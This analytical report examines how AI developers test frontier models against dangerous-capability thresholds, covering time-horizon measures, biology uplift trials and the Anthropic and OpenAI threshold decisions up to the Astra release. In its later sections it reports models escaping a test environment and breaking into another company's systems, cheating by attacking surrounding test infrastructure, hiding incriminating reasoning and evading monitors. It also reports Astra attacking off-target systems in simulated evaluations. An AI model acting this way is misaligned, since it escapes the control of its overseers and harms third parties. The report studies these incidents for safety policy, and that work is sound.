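Even a well-elicited score can be less exact than it looks. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), examined what happens if the human times are wrong. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 12 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 28. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Errors in the human times are therefore a smaller problem for forecasting the trend than for applying a threshold, which depends on a model's current horizon.

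The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly changes as the time it takes a human rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer that took "a tenfold longer horizon" as its warning sign would apply a different standard at each point on the scale.

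For biological risks, developers can use human experts' performance as a cut-off. If novices with the model do far worse than experts on the key tasks, the developer concludes that the obstacle remains. This assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only as novices approach expert level. Other cut-offs are hard to interpret. Ho and Berg examined a 2025 Anthropic trial in which participants with ordinary internet access had a baseline score of 25 percent. A fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk, but five times 25 percent is 125 percent, which is impossible if the scale ends at 100. Anthropic had published neither the scale's range nor the grading rubric, so outsiders could not tell whether the cut-off was strict, lenient or unreachable.

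Experts then have to combine results that may support different conclusions. The Forum acknowledges that there is no agreed method for turning even the most realistic simulation into an estimate of real-world risk. The difficulty remains even with better access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain.

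### Ruling out a danger and showing that it exists

A rule-out is a finding that a model is clearly below a threshold, and failure on an easy test can support one. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about growing viruses is very unlikely to guide a novice through the whole process. The argument works only if the dangerous act requires the ability being tested and the testers have seen the model's best performance.

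Passing an easy test establishes much less than failing it, since most people who can swim a length of a pool could not swim the Channel. A model with a perfect score in virology may or may not be able to help a novice make a weapon, because the score does not show whether the novice could get the equipment or carry out the steps by hand. In August 2024, *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* called this a "weird one-directionality", since a model that fails is probably safe but one that passes is not clearly dangerous.

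To show that a model has crossed a threshold, a tester needs a task that closely resembles the dangerous act and is about as hard. This is sometimes possible in cybersecurity, where a model can attack a realistic copy of a company's network. Nobody can safely or legally run a biological attack from start to finish, so evidence about biological thresholds will usually not amount to proof.

Many results therefore fall in between, where the developer can neither rule the danger out nor show that it exists. In that case, a company that presumes a model safe until tests show otherwise can release it without further safeguards, while one that presumes it dangerous until tests rule that out has to add them. SecureBio points out that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do far more harm than wrongly restricting a harmless one, which is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on showing that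 a model is not dangerous.

When a developer adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger, its safety argument comes to depend on those safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* described this change in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI stopped arguing that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities and began arguing that their safeguards would keep extremists from using those abilities. A reviewer then has to examine the filters and the security of the model's weights, and a capability test provides little evidence about either.

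### When models reach the top of the scale

To rule out that a model has reached a threshold, evaluators need a test that the model fails. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum, and it can then no longer distinguish between strong models or show that any of them is below a threshold. According to Ho and Berg, two of the three public benchmarks that developers used most often for biological risk were largely saturated by June 2025. The exception was a test of practical virology. Experts averaged only 22 percent on it in their own specialities, and leading models had already scored higher than that.

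METR ran into the same problem with its time horizons. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), so METR had to add longer ones. A few weeks later, Cotra (2026) still described the benchmark as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The best model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a company had set its threshold at a 40-hour working week, the central estimate would have been well below it, but the interval would not have ruled out that the model was already above it.

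Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), by a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt every task, to measure how long people need, would take 50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Models may also master the new tasks before the testers have finished preparing them. The researcher predicts that, if progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

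METR extended its tests later that year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, said the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones. It also said that in the original results, the time horizon, meaning the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, had doubled every four months. At that rate, the horizon would become eight times as long in about a year.

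METR also tried tasks without checkable answers, because research depends on judgement as well as coding. It had models design new AI evaluations and score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored arguments worse than people did. But within a year, newer models moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

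This is awkward for thresholds on automated research. Anthropic's threshold is whether models could replace all of the company's researchers, and much of the remaining doubt is about whether they can choose what to study and recognise a good result. People have to grade such work by hand, and they can disagree. OpenAI has found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier tasks in METR's original set, but specialists interpret the gap differently. A reviewer could take it as a sign that models are still far from replacing researchers, or that the companies have not yet learned to use them well.

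When benchmarks can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer can ask people for their judgment, as Anthropic did when it surveyed 16 of its researchers about one model. Staff know the work well, but outsiders have reason to distrust a company's survey of its own employees. Independent forecasters don't have that conflict of interest but may lack inside information. Outside assessors with confidential access could in principle have both knowledge and independence, though the public would have to trust their summaries. Developers could also measure how much a model helps people.

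### What an uplift trial can detect

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how many succeed in each group. This is closer to what many thresholds describe than a benchmark is, but a trial needs many participants to produce a clear result.

Take an invented trial with 50 people in each group. Five succeed without the model and ten succeed with it, so the success rates are 10 and 20 percent. The model appears to have doubled the success rate, but chance could easily account for a gap of five people. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary between repeated trials, is:

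√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 50 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.071, or 7.1 percentage points

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference of 10 points:

10 ± (1.96 × 7.1) ≈ −4 to +24 percentage points

The result is consistent with the model providing no help, but also with a 20-point increase, which would triple the success rate to 30 percent. The developer could truthfully say that the trial found no statistically significant effect, while a critic could point out that twice as many people succeeded with the model.

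If the model really raises success from 10 to 20 percent, a trial of this size has only about a 30 percent chance of detecting the effect. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent, which would take about 200 people per group. At that size, with the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 3 and 17 points and exclude zero.

Ruling out uplift is no easier. Suppose the model gives no help and 10 percent of each group succeed. With 50 people per group, the interval for the difference in success rates would run from about −12 to +12 percentage points, so the trial could not exclude a doubling of the success rate.

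### Two studies of biology novices

The largest laboratory trial to date had much the same difficulty. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use.

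The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with access to models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The researchers had planned the trial assuming rates of about 40 and 19 percent. With so few successes, the 95 percent interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Access to models might have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

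Other measures favoured the models. About 69 percent of the people who had them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the others, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the team added an analysis that pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues reasonably concluded that the models provided a modest benefit, but the interval also includes no benefit and a doubling of success.

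The trial could have overstated or understated the danger. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But an attacker might work for longer than the trial's eight weeks and be better at using AI than the participants, who had four hours of training. The models in the trial are also now several generations old.

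A study of on-screen work with models from the same period produced a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

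This study also had weaknesses. Only ten people worked on the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and another 47 attempted the coding problems. Participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected their effort, and a few found some of the questions online. The models often did better alone than novices did using them. A benchmark score can therefore overstate what a beginner would achieve with a model, and a trial with beginners can understate what a practised user would achieve.

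The two results are compatible because written problems test whether a model can supply expert knowledge, while laboratory work tests whether a beginner can use it. Which result matters more depends on whether knowledge or manual skill is the main obstacle to an attack, so a developer's choice of study largely determines its verdict before the study begins.

### Making better use of evaluations

SecureBio argues that people who dismiss evaluations are demanding evidence that nobody could afford to collect for every new model. It estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a fraction of that to rerun, while an adequate laboratory trial costs millions. SecureBio creates benchmarks, so it has an interest in this argument, but the difference in cost is real. Imperfect evidence can also be enough for some decisions. Ho and Berg did not think the biological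 evaluations of 2025 provided strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make weapons, but they thought the remaining uncertainty justified precautions.

SecureBio proposes combining the two kinds of evidence. Researchers would run a few large trials to find out which benchmark results best predict people's success in the laboratory. They could then use those benchmarks to estimate the uplift from later models. The prediction might fail for a new generation of models, so they would need to repeat the trials from time to time.

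Developers could also preregister their cut-offs, which means recording them before testing begins, to stop a company from changing them after seeing the score. The Forum sees that benefit but warns that testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it, so a rigid plan could commit them to a bad test. Hong and colleagues changed their cut-off after the sessions had ended, lowering the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, which had proved unrealistic under the conditions of the experiment. They did this before learning who had used the models, so they could not have picked the new figure to favour either group, and they disclosed the change.

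A safety margin would make the burden of proof explicit. If a company considered a 15-point rise in novices' success rate intolerable, it could promise to add safeguards unless the whole confidence interval was below 15 points. In the invented trial, the interval's upper end was 24 points, so the company would have to act even though the trial had not shown any uplift. This rule would encourage developers to run larger trials, because a narrower interval makes it easier to clear a harmless model. A company that acts only on statistically significant uplift has the opposite incentive, since a small trial is less likely to find any.

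Repeated testing by outsiders would help with elicitation in particular. A second team with its own prompts and tools may find abilities that the developer missed, and testing again after release can reveal what users have since learned to do with the model. The Forum suggests that developers could treat results as valid for a limited time. More testing would not help much if every team used the same poor proxy task.

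### How evaluation results do on the five tests

Evaluation results could pass the first of the five tests, because a developer can commit to a cut-off before it sees a score. Few developers do, and the Forum describes preregistration only as something some developers may sometimes choose to do.

Outsiders can check public benchmarks most easily, but strong models have saturated many of them. Developers often publish little about their more specialised biological tests, partly because the details could help an attacker. Ho and Berg accept that reason for withholding some details but not others, such as the range of possible scores.

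Competent reviewers should all calculate an interval of about −4 to +24 points from the invented trial, but they could still disagree about whether that result clears the model. A published rule on the burden of proof would settle that disagreement, but not one about whether knowledge or manual skill is the main obstacle to an attack.

The tests that are cheapest to repeat have the weakest link to harm. Even a large uplift trial measures success at a safe task. To estimate harm from that result, an analyst would also need to know how many people might attempt an attack, how likely they are to try, and how often they would succeed outside a supervised laboratory.

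When the evidence is inconclusive, whether a stated action follows depends on what the developer has promised to do in that case. Inconclusive results will become the usual outcome for the most capable models as they saturate more tests. A framework that specifies actions only for models above or below a threshold would then leave the most common case to the developer's discretion.

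## What happened when models came close to a threshold?

By 2025, developers were getting inconclusive results on models they wanted to release. Anthropic and OpenAI resolved the doubt differently, and OpenAI once resolved it in opposite ways for the same model.

### Anthropic's weapons threshold, May 2025

Anthropic's policy in 2025 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model before Claude Opus 4 had run under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a threshold close to the company's current one for known weapons. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. It had not concluded that the model had this ability, but said it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models.

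Some of the evidence came from the trial whose fivefold cut-off Ho and Berg criticised. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, about two and a half times as much. This was well below the fivefold cut-off for significant added risk. Anthropic gave more weight to the steady improvement in its models' knowledge of such weapons.

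Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, scored 42 percent and stayed at ASL-2. If the trial had been the only evidence, the dividing line would have fallen somewhere between 42 and 63 percent, and no published rule specified where. The decision on Opus 4 is still easier to endorse than a finding that the model was dangerous would have been. A reviewer only had to agree that the evidence left reasonable doubt, and a score two and a half times the baseline is a fair reason for doubt.

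Caution also caused fairly little disruption in this case. Anthropic had already prepared the ASL-3 safeguards, which included classifiers for a narrow set of weapons questions and limits on how much data could leave the systems holding the model's weights. Most customers would rarely notice either measure.

### Anthropic's automated-research threshold, February 2026

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. When the company assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the model scored too high on most of the automated tests for them to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on its own staff's judgment. None of the 16 employees it surveyed thought better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and the company concluded the model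 had not crossed the threshold.

These employees gave the model real research work every day, so their opinion was worth having. But their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent. People who differ that much about a tool's present effect may not be reliable judges of what it could do in three months. They also worked for the company whose release of the model depended on the answer.

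An outsider could not have repeated the exercise, because the main evidence was the private experience of 16 people. Anthropic conceded that this determination had been more subjective than it would like, and later replaced the threshold with the test of doubled progress.

OpenAI has also run short of tests for automated research. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the testing and safeguards of a model it released in September, reports that one older benchmark was close to saturation and another contained problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. In one replacement test, the model diagnoses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78 percent of them, below the company's cut-off, and OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold for self-improvement.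 This result is more definite than a staff survey. But nobody outside OpenAI can run a test built from its private research, and finding a bug that someone has already fixed is a different task from deciding what to study.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In the same month as Anthropic's survey, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, the first it treated as reaching the High threshold for cyberattacks. From past incidents, OpenAI had identified three skills that severe attacks require: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale. It chose a benchmark for each skill. Earlier models had each fallen short on at least one benchmark, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three cut-offs. On the benchmark of simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

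OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledged that good results on all three were necessary but not sufficient for the High threshold. The simulated networks were tidier than real ones and lacked the defences of a well-protected target. OpenAI therefore had no definitive evidence that the model was at the High level, but because it could not rule this out, it put its High safeguards against misuse in place. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Opus 4.

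The argument was over a different safeguard, protection against misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend). OpenAI's framework lists this protection for models with High cyber capability before large-scale use inside the company. The list of safeguards includes no further condition, but the next column of the same table describes the risks, one of which arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI took this phrase to limit the safeguard as well, so that only models with both abilities needed the protection. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

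*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments, which a new California law had made binding. The group argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, and that both its proxy tests and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in a later version. The Midas Project also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, while Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous.

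The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, because the safeguard is listed without the condition. OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, since a model that loses track of its task after an hour is less able to sabotage research or escape. But the framework already lets OpenAI argue that a model cannot act autonomously, as part of showing that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. The company could have accepted that the safeguard applied and then made this argument in a formal report to the Safety Advisory Group. It admitted in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity after the fact, would not have been adequate for such a report.

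The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI had no robust test or cut-off for it and relied on proxies, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not solve any challenge in its benchmark of multi-stage operations, which supports OpenAI's position. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult problems after tens of hours. OpenAI itself described the results on simulated networks as a sign of improved long-horizon autonomy. An outsider with all this evidence could have decided either way, because OpenAI had never specified how much autonomy was enough.

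### An early disagreement about Critical, July 2026

The next dispute concerned OpenAI's highest threshold. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyberattacks. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several specialists thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development.

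Calvin said the unreleased model very much appeared to meet the definition. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading, but saw a possible argument that it did not. The definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were severe enough. A stricter reader might want to see an attack that took control of the core of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI should explain how the threshold worked. The company did not explain this and said it was conducting a review.

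OpenAI later confirmed that it still rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The specialists had the published definition and a broad account of the incident, while the company also had the test results and full records. More disclosure might have narrowed the disagreement, but it would not have settled what "all severity levels" means. Johnston also returned to the February dispute, asking where the safeguards for long-range autonomy were, since these models had reportedly worked on their own for days.

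### OpenAI slows work on Astra, August 2026

Astra was a different model, and OpenAI said it had played no part in the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of evaluations and expert opinion. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter new security controls, and extended its monitoring for dangerous actions to every use of Astra as an agent. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the slowdown, and quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

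On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run and many tasks involving Astra remained on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. The new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computation needed for the work it covered. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework.

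The reason for the pause is not entirely clear. In the August statement, OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its systems. These accounts are compatible, since OpenAI could have had both reasons, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether it paused because of its threshold or would have paused anyway.

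### Did OpenAI follow its rule on halting development?

The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The following sequence comes from the company's own announcements.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's verdict on Astra | Work on hold | Work that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Internal Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Astra work that met them |
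| 18 August | May be Critical | The largest planned training run and many Astra tasks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| 28 August | No new verdict | Some smaller experimental runs | A large training run, which restarted |
| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparations for release |
| 3 September | Critical | None announced | Public release, with restricted cyber abilities |

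On a lenient reading, OpenAI kept its promise. The rule applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and OpenAI did not decide that Astra had reached it until 1 September, after introducing new requirements. The rule requires the company only to specify the standards, and OpenAI had also put many of the controls into operation. When OpenAI only expects a model to reach Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards during development but not a halt. OpenAI added such safeguards from 7 August.

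A stricter reader would say that "halt further development" ordinarily means halting all of it. Astra did not suddenly become dangerous on 1 September, and if it already had the Critical abilities when OpenAI first suspected them, the company continued some training on a Critical model for about three weeks. Under the lenient reading, the obligation to halt begins on the date of the verdict, which OpenAI chooses.

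Outsiders also had no standard for safeguards at the Critical level to consult in advance. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level, but it declared the threshold met under the old text. The closest equivalent to a standard is a passage in the September announcement, where OpenAI also judged Astra's safeguards to be sufficient. Under that passage, safeguards must prevent malicious users from using the model to attack well-protected critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without permission.

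The threshold still seems to have influenced OpenAI's behaviour. The company held back valuable training runs, delayed a flagship product and announced its doubts before it had to. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI based its verdict on benchmarks and on longer tests that its own experts supervised. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark in which models write exploits for known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI thought this result might be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one from its training data. OpenAI then built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two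 previously unknown flaws.

The expert-led tests came closer to the definition because Astra had to work without human help. The Astra system card says the experts watched for safety problems and confirmed the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. It broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the browser version tested lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release. In a separate test, it gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

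These results are striking, but two successes, against a browser and an operating system, do not clearly amount to the "many" critical systems in the definition. OpenAI did not specify whether Astra had met this condition, which concerns unknown flaws, or the alternative one about novel attacks, although its paraphrase resembles the first.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside test of the model on 226 challenges involving real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 scenarios on a separate benchmark of long operations, the one GPT-5.3-Codex had failed completely in February. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But it saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

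A reviewer could reasonably have placed Astra just below the Critical threshold using only Irregular's results, or above it using only OpenAI's expert-led tests. Reviewers on both sides would agree that Astra was far more capable than its predecessor, but would disagree about which targets count as "hardened". OpenAI included Irregular's finding in its system card but, given this doubt, chose the stricter rating.

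The biological assessment in the same system card is easier to check, because OpenAI gave numerical cut-offs. On one set of questions about practical laboratory problems, the cut-off was 80 percent, based on a baseline set by experts. Astra answered 63 percent correctly but refused many others. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct because it assumed someone might get past them, which raised the score to 90 percent. The model exceeded the cut-off on three of four such tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, even though two tests may have been saturated.

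To decide whether Astra was Critical for biological weapons, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction and design, and the model fell short on all four. On a test of which animal cells certain coronaviruses could enter, the best score was 0.45 and the cut-off was 0.75. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts about the cut-offs for the three newest tests, but found them difficult to set and called them preliminary. An outsider can't confirm that a model becomes dangerous at 0.75. The achievements in the cyber assessment are more obviously dangerous, but the card's text gives no score at which a model becomes Critical.

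### The release and its safeguards

Once OpenAI had declared the threshold met, the decision to release Astra depended on the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release on 3 September, describes stronger refusals, more monitoring and tighter internal security. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. When users asked for a working demonstration of an exploit, Astra completed 2.4 percent of the requests under standard settings and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue.

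After the Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on these safeguards and made a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. The public summary of the report omits details that might help an attacker. Four private companies searched for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company introduced countermeasures.

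It is harder to judge whether Astra might cause harm on its own initiative. OpenAI called Astra its best-aligned model so far. In one test, the company gave models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of cases, and Astra never did. But OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

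The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, got a less reassuring result. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, describes tests it ran before the model's release. The institute gave models a cybersecurity evaluation to complete and watched whether they attacked targets outside it. Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. No attack was real, because another AI model simulated the whole environment, and the institute had switched off the classifiers meant to block such behaviour.

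The two tests used different scenarios, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that Astra's restraint depends on the situation. OpenAI had already revised its system card on 9 September to acknowledge that finding no failures in its tests does not establish reliability elsewhere. Someone who fully accepted the Critical rating could therefore still dispute that the remaining risk was small enough, which was the judgement that mattered most for the release.

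### The UK institute's network test

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a test that bears on the Critical rating. The test used the hardest simulated network the institute had built. Specialists had reviewed the network's security design, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute concluded that cyber capability had advanced rapidly since April, when it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

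The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) emphasises that the researchers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the simulation had no security team watching for intruders, and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A real company's defenders might have noticed an intruder in that time.

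GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). If its true success rate on the test network were below about 78 percent, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 12 independent runs (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Its success was therefore probably not luck, but further runs on the same network would give little evidence of how it would do on others.

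The test is mainly evidence about the part of the definition covering novel attacks on hardened targets, since the models had to find their own route through a well-protected network. It is weaker evidence about "many" real critical systems, because it involved only one simulated system. It also gives some support to OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-5.6 Sol as High despite the July incident, although the institute did not test the unreleased model involved in that incident. The results appeared three months after Astra's release, so they could not have informed the original decision.

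### Precautionary and permissive readings

Anthropic applied its weapons threshold cautiously, treating Opus 4 as if it had crossed the threshold because tests could not rule that out. It was more permissive about Opus 4.6 and automated research. The tests that might have ruled out the danger no longer worked, and the company accepted its employees' opinion instead.

OpenAI combined the two approaches in its assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex. It added safeguards against misuse without proof that the model had High cyber capability, but it left out the safeguard against misalignment even though it could not rule out long-range autonomy. If it had treated autonomy as it treated cyber capability, it would have needed that safeguard before using the model widely inside the company. With the approach it took to autonomy, it could have released the model without the High cyber safeguards.

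The companies were most cautious where they already had safeguards to apply. Anthropic had its classifiers ready for Opus 4, and OpenAI had spent months preparing its defences against misuse before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's monitoring of internal use was not yet good enough, and the company concluded that this safeguard was unnecessary. This pattern may reflect self-interest, but a few decisions cannot establish a motive, and companies may sensibly prepare first for the dangers they think most likely. Astra fits the pattern only in part, because OpenAI accepted expensive delays while it built new protections, though it read "halt" narrowly enough to continue some of the work.

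A developer could remove much of this discretion by stating the burden of proof in each condition of its framework. OpenAI's rule could have required protection against misalignment for any model with High cyber capability unless tests rule out long-range autonomy. No robust test was available in February, so anyone who read the system card would have known that the model needed this protection.

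Such a rule would become less useful as models improved, because once tests can no longer rule out a danger, every new model fails and the threshold doesn't distinguish between them. The decision then depends on the safeguards, and OpenAI gave no figure for how much risk could remain once Astra's were in place.

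## How have developers rewritten their thresholds?

Developers often revise the frameworks that set their thresholds. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both changed what their thresholds cover. OpenAI judged Astra against a framework that it had already promised to rewrite. A revision can correct a bad rule or remove one that has become burdensome, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which has happened.

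The table lists the main changes. A change counts as looser if it reduced what the developer had to do, even if there were good reasons for it. Most of Anthropic's stated reasons come from the changelog attached to its current policy.

| Date and version | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | A model that could copy itself and survive on its own needed stronger safeguards | Such a model needs more tests, and Anthropic speeds up its preparations | At the level first considered, the ability did not warrant stronger safeguards | Looser |
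| Oct 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | Pre-specified tests showed whether a model had reached a threshold | Anthropic must argue that the model is far enough below it | Fixed tests can miss new dangers or react too early | Different |
| Oct 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | A full assessment after three months of improvements to a model | A full assessment after six months | Frequent testing crowded out thorough testing | Looser |
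| Oct 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | Anthropic might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency" | It might lower safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones | None in the changelog | Looser |
| Mar 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | Anthropic would define the next safety level's tests by the time it built a model at the current level | It reconsiders all its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Looser |
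| Mar 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | No threshold for helping state weapons programmes | A new threshold for substantial help to such programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Stricter |
| Apr 2025, OpenAI 2 | Release only if the risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | Release of a High model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Two levels link more clearly to duties | Different |
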